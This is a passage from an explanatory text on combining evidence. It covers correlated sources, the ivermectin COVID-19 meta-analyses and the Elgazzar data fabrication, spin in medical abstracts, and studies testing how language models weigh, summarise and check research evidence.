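A formula shows how much less. Suppose k sources estimate the same quantity with equal precision, and each estimate has variance σ², the square of its standard error. The correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then:

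σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent sources has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If k sources have unrelated errors, they count as k independent sources, but if their errors are identical, as in exact duplicates, they count as one. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, ten sources count as only 2.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would count as no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In practice, reviewers rarely know the correlation between real studies and have to estimate it or try several values.

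Shao, Rezaei and Kamali avoided this difficulty in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) by inventing puzzles in which the correlation was known. Each puzzle has a yes-or-no answer and two sources that give three reports each. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly the errors within a source were correlated and gave the models all the numbers needed to calculate the exact probability of "yes". They credit the formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler.

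The table covers the case where all six reports are "yes" and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The probabilities in the last column follow from Shao and colleagues' exact weights.

| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports, by the formula | Exact worth in the puzzle | Correct probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 89% |
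| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 78% |

The formula is only approximate here because it assumes normally distributed errors, while these reports are either right or wrong. Counting each source once always gives 78%, which is correct if the reports within each source are copies but much too low if they err independently. Counting all six reports in full always gives 98%, which is correct only if they err independently.

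Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models nearly 3,000 puzzles, with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. They measured a model's error as the squared difference between its probability and the correct one. The table below shows how much the instruction changed the average error. Negative values mean the answers improved.

| Model | Reports within a source err independently | Reports within a source always agree |
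|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5-5 | +0.044 | 0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | +0.044 | 0 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| gpt-6-luna | −0.014 | Not clearly different from 0 |

Without the instruction, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol were almost exactly right in nearly every puzzle. With it, they discarded four of the six reports and became substantially less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.044, or a typical error of about 21 percentage points. When the reports within a source always agreed, the discarded ones contained no extra information, so the instruction did no harm.

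Claude-haiku-5-5 tended to give too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. The instruction therefore helped it when those reports were fully dependent and hurt it when they were independent. Gpt-6-luna made too little use of the reports, so its answers stayed too close to its starting probability. It seldom followed the instruction exactly, but its answers moved somewhat closer to the correct ones. Kawada and Kellis (2026) likewise found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that the same evidence can help weaker models and harm stronger ones.

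A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm, increasing error by at most 0.0002 for any of the four models. But it also helped claude-haiku-5-5 less when the reports were fully dependent, reducing its error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the stricter instruction.

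These puzzles are much easier than judging real studies, because the models were given the exact correlation. In a follow-up on 998 puzzles, Shao and colleagues withheld some of the numbers and described the dependence only in words. Claude-opus-5-5 matched the exact answer in 32% of the puzzles and gpt-6.1-sol in 44%, whereas both had matched it in all of them when they had the numbers. The lower scores don't necessarily reflect poor reasoning, since the exact answer depended on the withheld numbers.

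Krishna and colleagues describe a compromise that the Cochrane handbook recommends for clinical trials, in which reviewers link all the reports of a study and keep the useful information from each. The trial then counts once for each outcome, but a later paper can still supply outcomes or follow-up that the original lacked. One of the ondansetron duplicates, however, combined patients from an earlier paper with new ones. Discarding it would lose the new patients, and including it in full would count the earlier ones again. Unless the paper reported the two groups separately, a reviewer would have to ask its authors for the data.

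## Ivermectin: weak and unreliable trials given full weight

The usual meta-analysis weights take no account of trial quality, so a review that counts every patient only once can still go wrong if some of the trials were badly run. In 2021 several reviews concluded that ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. Their conclusion depended on trials with serious flaws and on one with apparently fabricated data.

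### The reviews that found fewer deaths

The best known of these reviews was *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Hill, Garratt and colleagues, 2021). Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool had presented an early version around the start of that year, reporting 83% fewer deaths (a risk ratio of 0.17), as Paul Sax, who edited the journal that later published the paper, recalls in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). By publication in July, further studies had lowered the apparent benefit to 56% fewer deaths.

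The table compares the published version with two other reviews from the same months. The figures for the first and third rows come from Collins, in *Reviews of ivermectin for COVID-19*.

| Review | Trials | Patients | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues, as first published | 11 | 2,127 | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| A review with searches up to April 2021 | 15 | 2,438 | 0.38 | 0.19 to 0.73 |
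| Roman and colleagues | 10 (all outcomes) | 1,173 | 0.37 | 0.12 to 1.13 |

In Hill's 11 trials, 35 of 1,064 patients died on ivermectin and 93 of 1,063 without it. The second team rated the certainty of its result as moderate and wrote that ivermectin was likely to have a significant impact on the pandemic.

Roman and colleagues concluded that ivermectin was not a viable treatment, although their estimate was almost the same as the second team's. Their confidence interval was wide enough to include an 88% reduction in deaths, so it did not justify that conclusion. The quality of the trials was a better reason for scepticism, and they rated the evidence on deaths as very low quality. OrthoEvidence's *Meta-analyses Are Only As Good As The Studies They Combine* describes a sharper contrast between a review that pooled 15 trials and found a benefit and another that included only two and found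 no clear effect.

### The Elgazzar preprint

The most favourable evidence came from a preprint that Ahmed Elgazzar and five other researchers at two Egyptian universities posted online in November 2020, before peer review. It described a trial with 600 patients, the largest ivermectin trial at that time. The risk ratio for death was 0.08, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.35.

The preprint linked to a data file behind a paywall and a password. Jack Lawrence, a medical student, paid for access and guessed the password, which was 1234. Nick Brown, who specialises in finding errors in numerical data, then analysed the file in *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (2021). About 79 patients' records were nearly identical to those of other patients, and entire blocks repeated the same misspelling, "coguh". Occasional small differences between the copies made a copy-and-paste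 error unlikely. All the copied records were in the control groups.

Lawrence described further problems in Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*:

- Duplicates made up around half of the recorded deaths.
- The preprint reported four deaths among control patients with mild or moderate disease, but the file had none. For severely ill patients on ivermectin, the preprint reported two deaths and the file had four.
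- Almost half of the patients who died had done so before 8 June 2020, when the trial supposedly began.
- Every severely ill control patient was in intensive care, while some of the severely ill patients on ivermectin were on ordinary wards.

The last point alone could make ivermectin look effective, because the control patients were probably sicker to begin with. Research Square, which hosted the preprint, withdrew it on 14 July 2021, eight days after the journal published Hill's review. Medical Brief reported that Elgazzar said the file was not his working dataset, but the preprint had called it the "study data master sheet".

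Both teams that found a benefit had been in contact with the trial's investigators. Hill had asked them about their data, and they repeatedly assured him that it was sound. The second team had received data from them by email and judged the trial's randomisation and allocation concealment satisfactory. Such judgements usually rely on the investigators' own description of what they did, so they offer little protection if that description is untrue.

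### Removing the doubtful trials in steps

Hill offered to retract the paper, and the journal announced in August that it would do so (Retraction Watch, 2021). He and his colleagues first prepared a revised version, which left out the Elgazzar trial and a Lebanese trial that also seemed to contain duplicated patients. Its main analysis excluded eight more trials because of a high risk of bias. One was an Iranian trial by Niaee and colleagues, in which the treatment groups differed significantly at the start.

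In early 2022 Hill and two co-authors published a separate reanalysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19: Addressing Potential Bias and Medical Fraud*. They grouped the trials by risk of bias, using raw data where they could get it, and compared the results as they removed the less reliable groups.

| Trials included | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials in the first published version | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
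| Without suspected fraud or high risk of bias | 0.90 | 0.57 to 1.42 |
| Only trials at low risk of bias | 0.96 | 0.56 to 1.66 |

The first two rows are not perfectly comparable, because the revised version also had a later search date. Still, the apparent reduction in deaths shrank from 56% to 10% and then to 4%, and neither of the smaller figures is distinguishable from zero.

Removing only the Elgazzar trial would not have fixed the result. Its confidence interval was so wide that it can have had at most about 16% of the weight in the first version. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the other trials would have given a risk ratio of 0.5 to 0.6, which still looks like a large benefit. When newspapers said that most positive reviews would reverse without Elgazzar, the second team called the claim unsustainable. They were probably right about the arithmetic, but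 the remaining benefit came largely from other poor trials.

*Ivermectin under scrutiny*, an independent review, found the same pattern. The odds ratio for death was about 0.35 in trials at high risk of bias and 0.89 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The pooled result also changed substantially when the reviewers left out the Niaee trial.

A few biased trials can have this much influence because averaging does not remove a bias that they share. Suppose a drug does nothing, but trials with 40% of the weight wrongly find a risk ratio of 0.2. Meta-analysts average risk ratios on a logarithmic scale, so the pooled ratio would be:

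exp(0.4 × ln 0.2 + 0.6 × ln 1) = 0.53

Adding more trials of both kinds in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 0.53 but would not move the estimate closer to 1. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, therefore recommends excluding trials with "huge unknown biases" before pooling. The post was a response to a meta-analysis of 29 ivermectin studies with a risk ratio of 0.33 and a narrow interval.

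Worm infections may also explain part of ivermectin's apparent benefit. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* grouped 12 trials by how common strongyloidiasis, an infection with a parasitic threadworm, was in each region. The risk ratio for death was 0.25 (0.09 to 0.70) where the infection was common and 0.84 (0.60 to 1.18) where it was rare. This explanation is plausible because steroids given for COVID-19 can make the infection deadly, and ivermectin kills the worm. The analysis left out trials suspected of fraud, but it rested on few deaths, and other differences between regions could have produced the same pattern. Even if the explanation is right, ivermectin would be preventing deaths from the worm infection, which is no reason to give it to COVID-19 patients who don't have that infection.

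### A weak source and a false source

A weak trial and a fabricated one both pass a citation check, but for different reasons. Suppose the control patients in a trial happened to be sicker at the start, and the paper includes the figures that show it. The reporting is honest, and a summary can repeat the result accurately. Giving that result full weight is an error in the synthesis, which another reader could find by checking the paper's description of the patients.

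When a trial is fabricated, the source itself is false. A summary stating that two severely ill patients died on ivermectin in the Elgazzar trial matches the preprint, whatever happened in the hospitals. The summary's author could combine the trial results correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because one of them was invented. This part of the ivermectin case is therefore a borderline example of an error in combining evidence.

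The two problems overlap. In January 2021, six months before the preprint was withdrawn, South Africa's health department judged it to have a high risk of bias because it reported too few details, according to Grftr News. A reviewer who excluded it for that reason would have avoided the fabricated data without suspecting fraud. After Research Square withdrew the preprint, an author who knew this and still gave the trial full weight was making an ordinary error in combining evidence.

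### Exclusions chosen before and after the results

Removing bad trials can also distort a review's conclusion if the reviewer already knows the trials' results. Almost every trial has some fault, and reviewers notice faults more easily in a trial with an unwelcome result.

Suppose ten equally precise trials test a useless drug, and a reviewer finds reasons to drop the two with the most favourable results. Even if the other eight have no flaws, their pooled result will on average make the drug look harmful, by about 0.9 standard errors. Dropping the two least favourable would make it look helpful by the same amount.

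Hill and colleagues are open to this suspicion because they excluded the trials at high risk of bias from their main analysis after the first version had appeared. They could reply that they used a standard Cochrane tool and that other reviews had made similar exclusions. Removing the Elgazzar trial is easier to defend, since it was removed for duplicated patients, and reviewers would have had the same reason to remove it if it had found no benefit.

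The usual safeguard is a protocol, a plan that reviewers write before they see the results. It can specify how they will judge risk of bias, for which outcome, and which ratings will exclude a trial from the main analysis. Cruciani, Pati and colleagues (2021) planned their comparison by trial quality in this way in *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19*. Reviewers can't list fraudulent trials in advance, but a protocol can require tests for duplicated records or impossible numbers in every trial, including those that found no benefit.

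Criteria fixed in advance still leave room for judgement. The second team of 2021 worked from a protocol and tested its result by leaving out the trials it considered more prone to bias. The risk ratio fell from 0.38 to 0.29, so the drug looked even better. This team had judged the randomisation satisfactory in both the Elgazzar and Niaee trials, whereas Hill's team rated Niaee as high risk. Two teams can therefore follow the same rule, "exclude trials at high risk of bias", and move the estimate in opposite directions. Hiding trial results from the people who rate the trials would help, although it would not have revealed the problems in Elgazzar's data.

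Later trials offer a better test because nobody choosing exclusions in 2021 could have known their results. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* combined 40 randomised trials, including later and larger ones. The risk ratio for death was 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) among hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) among outpatients, and ivermectin did not clearly shorten recovery either. Leaving out the trials at high risk of bias gave 0.93, so the conclusion no longer depended on the exclusions. For hospital patients, the intervals rule out the 56% and 62% reductions reported in 2021, but not a 20% reduction. The evidence for outpatients is much less precise because they seldom die of COVID-19.

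*Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, a review of phase III trials (large, late-stage drug trials), also reports that most studies found no significant reduction in deaths or severity. This finding is a count of studies with significant results, so it adds less evidence than the pooled estimate.

Cochrane's first review, in July 2021, did not support using ivermectin outside clinical trials, Offord reported in *The Scientist*. Its later update found no reliable evidence for the drug, according to *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*. An article from the Cato Institute (2026) disputes Cochrane's work. It counts 106 clinical studies of ivermectin, describes many of them as good, and argues that the Cochrane reviewers relied on poor trials and combined them badly. Reviewers' choices can be fairly criticized, as the reviews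 of 2021 showed. But the 40-trial estimate barely changed when the high-risk trials were excluded, so a different choice of trials is unlikely to reveal a large effect on deaths.

### Requiring patient-level data

Lawrence, Kyle Sheldrick and colleagues proposed a much stricter safeguard in a 2021 letter to *Nature Medicine*. Reviewers would need each trial's patient-level data (a separate record for every participant) and would exclude any trial whose investigators did not provide it. Lawrence and colleagues called meta-analyses based only on summary data "inherently unreliable". According to Medical Xpress (2021), they thought anonymisation and early planning could deal with privacy concerns.

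The Elgazzar case strongly supports the proposal. Even the most careful reading of the preprint would not have revealed the copied patients, but Brown found them within hours of receiving the file. Patient-level data can also correct honest mistakes, such as the omission of heart attacks from the rosiglitazone summaries.

Other researchers replied in the same journal with *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022). The stricter rule would make reviews more expensive, because someone would have to pay for reviewers to negotiate for each dataset, work out what its columns mean and test it for errors. A review of 20 or 30 trials could also take much longer, which matters when doctors are choosing treatments in a pandemic.

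Access to the data may be a harder problem. Investigators can refuse to share their records, lose them or lack permission to release them. In the rosiglitazone reanalysis, a strict rule would have discarded the 103 trials with only summaries, however well the investigators had run them. Such a rule could also introduce bias if companies shared data from favourable trials more readily than data from others.

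Even with the data, reviewers can't be sure that a trial is genuine. A more careful fabricator could have invented 600 different patients, and reviewers would then have needed hospital records to detect the fraud.

Some tests need only the published figures. Sheldrick noticed that several standard deviations in the Elgazzar preprint were impossible given the ranges printed in the same table. Reviewers could run such tests on every trial and request patient-level data only from those that determine the conclusion, which for ivermectin would have included Elgazzar and Niaee. This would take far less work than the full proposal, though reviewers would still have to decide in advance what to do with an important trial whose investigators refused to share their data.

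## Emphasis and order: an experiment on clinicians and a test of automatic checkers

The favourable ivermectin reviews printed a pooled risk ratio, which a sceptical reader could recalculate. Many summaries contain no such number and convey a verdict through what appears in the title, what is described at length or what comes last. Several randomised experiments have measured how emphasis affects readers, and a test of automatic checkers shows that they easily miss when information is presented in a misleading order.

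### What counts as spin

Medical researchers call misleading emphasis "spin". Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*, define it as reporting, intentional or not, that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show. Their definition leaves out emphasis that makes a treatment look worse, which can mislead just as much.

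They identified 39 types, 13 of them specific to systematic reviews. One common type is stressing the outcomes or subgroups that favour the treatment. Another is focusing on individual studies with good results instead of the meta-analysis that includes them. Authors can also hide how little evidence supports the main result. One review included 36 trials, but its abstract did not mention that only eight of them contributed to the meta-analysis of the main outcome. A summary citing it as "a review of 36 trials" would pass a citation check.

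Some spin goes beyond emphasis. A review of albumin, a fluid given to seriously ill patients, concluded that it was safe. The pooled risk ratio for death was 1.11, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.28, so the data were compatible with a 28% higher risk of death. A reader who checked the interval could object to the conclusion.

Stressing a favourable outcome can mislead even when the author gives its p-value. Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes. The chance that at least one is significantly better with the treatment is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A reader told mainly about that outcome needs to know about the other 19 to judge it.

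Spin is common. *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* found it in 76 of 200 abstracts. The most common type, with 40 cases, was selective reporting or overemphasis of favourable results. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of myeloma, a blood cancer. In 12 of those 25, the authors stressed secondary outcomes although the main result did not show a benefit.

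Yavchitz and colleagues asked 122 people from Cochrane to rank the 21 types that can occur in an abstract by how likely they were to mislead. Unsupported treatment recommendations ranked first, misleading titles second and selective emphasis on favourable outcomes third. Dwelling on individual studies instead of the meta-analysis ranked 18th. The rankings are expert opinions, and only about a quarter of the people invited took part.

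### The SPIIN trial

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues measured the effect of spin on readers in a randomised trial called SPIIN (*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, 2014). They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials. Yun, Zhang and colleagues, who later reused the abstracts in *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), report that each trial had at least 100 patients and no significant difference on any main outcome, but that its authors had overstated the benefit. Boutron's team rewrote each abstract without spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length. In both versions they replaced the drug names with labels such as "treatment A" and removed the titles, authors and journals.

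The readers were 300 clinicians who had published trials, worked on them as investigators or reviewed French grant applications. Half received an abstract with spin and half one without, and none knew the hypothesis. The main question was "Based on this abstract, do you think treatment A would be beneficial to patients?" They answered on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports an average answer of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.35 (p = 0.03). Judging from the interval, the effect is fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and could be close to zero. Both averages were well below the midpoint, so most of these clinicians probably remained doubtful about the treatment. However, they had more experience with trials than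 most people who read abstracts.

The clinicians rated the trials as less rigorous when the abstract had spin (4.5 compared with 5.1) but were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 compared with 4.3). Some may have noticed the spin and trusted the trial less without fully discounting the benefit the spin suggested. Their ratings of the study's importance and of the value of another trial did not differ significantly.

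Yun and colleagues print a pair of abstracts that shows what the rewriting changed. The trial compared two drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer, and its main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. Both abstracts gave a hazard ratio of 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other drug, with results "slightly favoring" it. The rewritten conclusion was that treatment A "was not more effective". The rewritten version also added the death rates, which were similar in the two groups, and a non-significant result for another outcome.

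That interval is compatible with treatment A slowing progression by 26% or speeding it up by 14%, so neither conclusion quite follows from it. The rewritten conclusion treats a non-significant result as evidence of no benefit, the mistake that Altman and Bland warned about. So although SPIIN shows that wording and selection affect readers, it does not show that readers of the rewritten abstracts were always closer to the truth.

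SPIIN also measured ratings, not treatment decisions. A doctor choosing a cancer drug would normally consult guidelines and colleagues and consider the patient's other illnesses. A difference of 0.71 points on one abstract might change very few prescriptions, or it might matter when a doctor is undecided.

### Patients, students and primary care doctors

Spin had larger effects on patients. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) gave news stories about drug studies to 900 people, mostly patients, from an online health community and asked them to rate, again from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

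| Readers and text | With spin | Without spin | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, abstracts of cancer trials (SPIIN) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.35 |
| Patients and carers, news about animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Patients and carers, news about early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Patients and carers, news about later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 3.2 |

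Inexperience with research may explain part of the gap between patients and clinicians. The news stories also had more spin than the abstracts and fewer figures that readers could use to correct for it. But Boutron and colleagues added warnings to the rewritten stories, so the experiment tested more than the removal of spin. One warning stated that less than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. That warning would probably lower ratings even in a story without spin.

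In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) separated the effect of spin from that of statistical significance. They invented a trial of two drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil, and wrote four versions of its abstract. In every version, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. The p-value was 0.06 in two versions and 0.04 in the other two, with only a slight difference in the confidence intervals. At each p-value, one version had spin in the title, results and conclusion, including favourable results for women and for patients who took their medication as directed.

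The readers were 297 health students and professionals, mostly French students. They rated their agreement with the statement "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

| | Median agreement without spin | Median agreement with spin |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |
| p = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |

When the result was not significant, spin raised the median rating from 1 to 6. When it was significant, spin made no visible difference, but the median without spin was already at the top of the scale. Significance had a larger effect than spin. Without spin, a p-value below 0.05 raised the median from 1 to 7, although the difference between the drugs was the same. A reader who ignored the threshold would have given both abstracts without spin nearly the same moderate rating. The experiment used only one invented trial, and about a quarter of the people assigned an abstract did not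 complete the questionnaire.

DOCTOR, a Japanese trial of 567 primary care doctors, found no clear effect of overstating an abstract's conclusion. The researchers varied only whether the conclusion was overstated, and made sure that the methods and results sections reported the main outcomes properly. Jankowski and colleagues note that the DOCTOR team also removed subgroup results from the abstracts. An overstated conclusion may therefore do little harm when readers can easily see the main result, while an author's choice of which results to present may do more. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the trials also used different abstracts and readers.

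In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019), 127 of the 286 Japanese doctors who read an overstated conclusion accepted it, rating its validity at 5 or more out of 10. Doctors who had been in practice longer were more likely to accept it. Those who had led clinical research were less likely to, but they also gave low ratings to sound conclusions more often, so general scepticism may explain part of the difference.

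### Language models and the SPIIN abstracts

Yun and colleagues asked 22 language models from 2023 and 2024 the SPIIN questions. On average, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, nearly five times the difference among the clinicians. Every model showed a larger difference than the clinicians did.

One pair of abstracts concerned a test added to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The version with spin emphasized that adding the test detected more precancerous changes in women with mildly abnormal screening results (14.4% compared with 11.4%). The rewritten version gave the result for all women (21.8% compared with 19.9%), a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the benefit 7 out of 10 based on the first version and 3 based on the second.

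When asked to identify spin, the models classified 67% of abstracts correctly on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. Even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were swayed by spin more than the clinicians were. Asking the models to look for spin before rating the benefit reduced the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14. The instruction helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin.

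Spin also carried over into summaries. The models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three of them, acting as judges, rated the benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher in summaries of abstracts with spin than in summaries of abstracts without it. A summary can therefore repeat a trial's misleading emphasis even if the summary's author adds none.

All these models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. A larger difference in ratings between the versions also doesn't necessarily mean a larger error, because a model might have rated the treatment too low after reading that it "was not more effective", rather than too high after reading the version with spin.

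### True events in a misleading order

Zheng and colleagues tested automatic checkers on texts that mislead by the order in which they present events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy then goes out with John. If the story begins with Amy and John's outing, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, and the reader blames Amy even though every event happened.

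Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 instances based on television transcripts and literary texts. Each starts with a source text and an accurate summary of it. GPT-4o mini split the summary into events, software shuffled them, and the model then wrote a new text one event at a time, treating each as happening after the last. For n events, the degree of disorder is:

disorder = pairs of events in the wrong order / [n(n − 1) / 2]

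Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a disorder of 0.1. Zheng and colleagues made four misleading versions of each summary, with disorder ranging from about 0.1 to 0.85. The versions with the least disorder are the hardest to detect. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 misleading versions and judged that nearly all had changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

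The researchers measured each checker with AUC-ROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen accurate summary above a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counted as half. The probability is given here as a percentage, so random guessing gets 50 and a perfect checker gets 100.

| Checker | How it checks the text | Average AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One atomic fact at a time | 50.45 |
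| SummaC, better of two versions | One sentence at a time | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | One fact at a time, plus the order of events | 65.25 |

FActScore had little chance of doing better, since rearranging the facts does not change its score. GPT-4o mini did better when it judged the whole text, but it would still have ranked a misleading version above the accurate one more than a third of the time. Its instructions covered unsupported statements and factual errors but not the order of events, so it might have done better with a more suitable prompt. Newer models might also do better.

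DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own attempt to fix the problem. A language model first separates the events in a text from descriptions that do not depend on time, such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks each item against the source, then lists the correct events in the order the source gives and in the order the text gives. The score is:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

S_E is the share of events that are correct, S_D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of all items that are events. S_EO is 1 minus the disorder between the two lists. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but the disorder is 0.35. Its FActScore would be 100%, but its DoveScore would be 0.8 × 1 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 1, or 72%.

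DoveScore scored 14.8 points higher than FActScore using the same model, but only one point higher than GPT-4o mini assessing the whole text. On the texts with the least disorder, it scored 57.87, slightly below GPT-4o mini. If the model had split, checked and sorted the events perfectly, every accurate summary would have scored 100% and every rearranged one would have scored less. The low result must therefore come largely from mistakes in these steps, and Zheng and colleagues say that sorting in particular needs more research.

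MontageLie is weak evidence about research summaries because its texts are stories, each drawn from a single source. Unlike events in a story, trials in a review usually have no correct order. An author may present five trials by date, size or quality, and DoveScore can't determine which should come first.

Chronology matters in some research summaries. Hill's ivermectin review, for example, included the Elgazzar trial and appeared shortly before Research Square withdrew the trial's preprint. If a summary described the withdrawal first and then the review, readers would probably assume that Hill's team had knowingly used discredited data, even if each sentence matched its source. Adding the dates would prevent this misunderstanding.

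### When emphasis is fair

Yavchitz and colleagues acknowledge that review authors must choose which outcomes and analyses to stress, but see a risk of bias when this choice is made after the protocol is written. A useful test is whether an author would have given a result the same prominence if it had been the opposite. The main outcome named in a protocol usually passes this test, but a subgroup that the author mentions only because it was significant fails it.

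Giving every study equal space would not be fair either. A rare but deadly side effect deserves more attention than a common mild one, and a large, well-run trial may deserve more than a dozen poor ones. Krueger trusted the Tennessee class-size experiment more than Hanushek's 277 estimates, with good reason, because the experiment used random assignment. Another author might stress a small, flawed trial because it favoured a drug. Both would be emphasising one study, so a checker would need to know the quality of the evidence to tell fair emphasis from spin.

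Authors can also get the emphasis wrong without meaning to. Yavchitz and colleagues describe a study in which doctors and final-year medical students were asked to choose conclusions for the abstracts of four Cochrane reviews. Most could not choose a conclusion that matched both the direction of the effect and the strength of the evidence.

*An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which an editorial intervention to reduce spin in abstract conclusions had no significant effect.

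## Language models set against Cochrane reviews

The models in the spin experiments read abstracts that already included conclusions. Other researchers have given models a set of texts, asked for the overall conclusion, and checked it against films' review scores or Cochrane reviews. Since the models receive the right texts, a wrong answer can't be due to a poor search.

In an early study, *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the abstracts of the trials in 50 Cochrane reviews and had it summarise each trial, then draw a conclusion from its own summaries. According to medical experts, the summaries supported most of these conclusions, but more than half of the conclusions disagreed with those of the Cochrane authors. GPT-3 reported a benefit in most cases, while the Cochrane authors seem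 to have been more cautious. GPT-3 also copied many sentences nearly word for word, so a conclusion could agree with some of the trials while misrepresenting the whole set.

### Agreement, order and composition

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested summarisers ranging from small models trained for the task to GPT-4. Their medical data came from about 2,600 Cochrane reviews of 16,500 trials. They also used film reviews, because the right overall verdict on a film is easy to calculate. The website Rotten Tomatoes collects critics' reviews and publishes the share that are positive, along with a short summary by its staff.

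In both cases the researchers treated the expected verdict as a weighted average:

z = Σ αⱼzⱼ / n

Here zⱼ is the sentiment of review j or the result of trial j, αⱼ is its weight, and n is the number of texts. Film reviews all have the same weight, so the expected verdict is a count of votes. Counting is correct here, unlike in medicine, because the website's score is defined as a count.

One test measured how well the summaries agreed with the expected verdict. For films, a separate model rated the sentiment of each summary, and the researchers compared these ratings with the website's scores using R², which is 1 if the ratings track the scores perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

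To test the effect of order, the researchers shuffled the texts and asked for a new summary each time. Order doesn't change a weighted average, but the sentiment of the film summaries varied noticeably. For some Cochrane reviews, models reported a significant effect with the trials in one order and no significant effect in another. GPT-4's summaries varied less than those of most other models. Some of its variation may have been random, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

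In the last test, the researchers took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on until none were left. They then did the same with the negative reviews. The summaries should have become steadily more negative or more positive, but for most models their sentiment changed little until the reviews had changed a lot.

| Summaries written by | R² with all the reviews | R² after deleting reviews |
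|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.697 | not applicable |

GPT-4 did best when given all the reviews, but fell below both of the smaller models in the table when the mix of reviews changed. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised the original summaries. This is plausible because the prompt included the film's title, so GPT-4 could have relied on what it already knew about the film's reception. If so, the 0.808 overstates how well it combined the reviews. GPT-4's advantage over the human writers is also doubtful, because its summaries were about four times as long and gave the sentiment model more text to rate.

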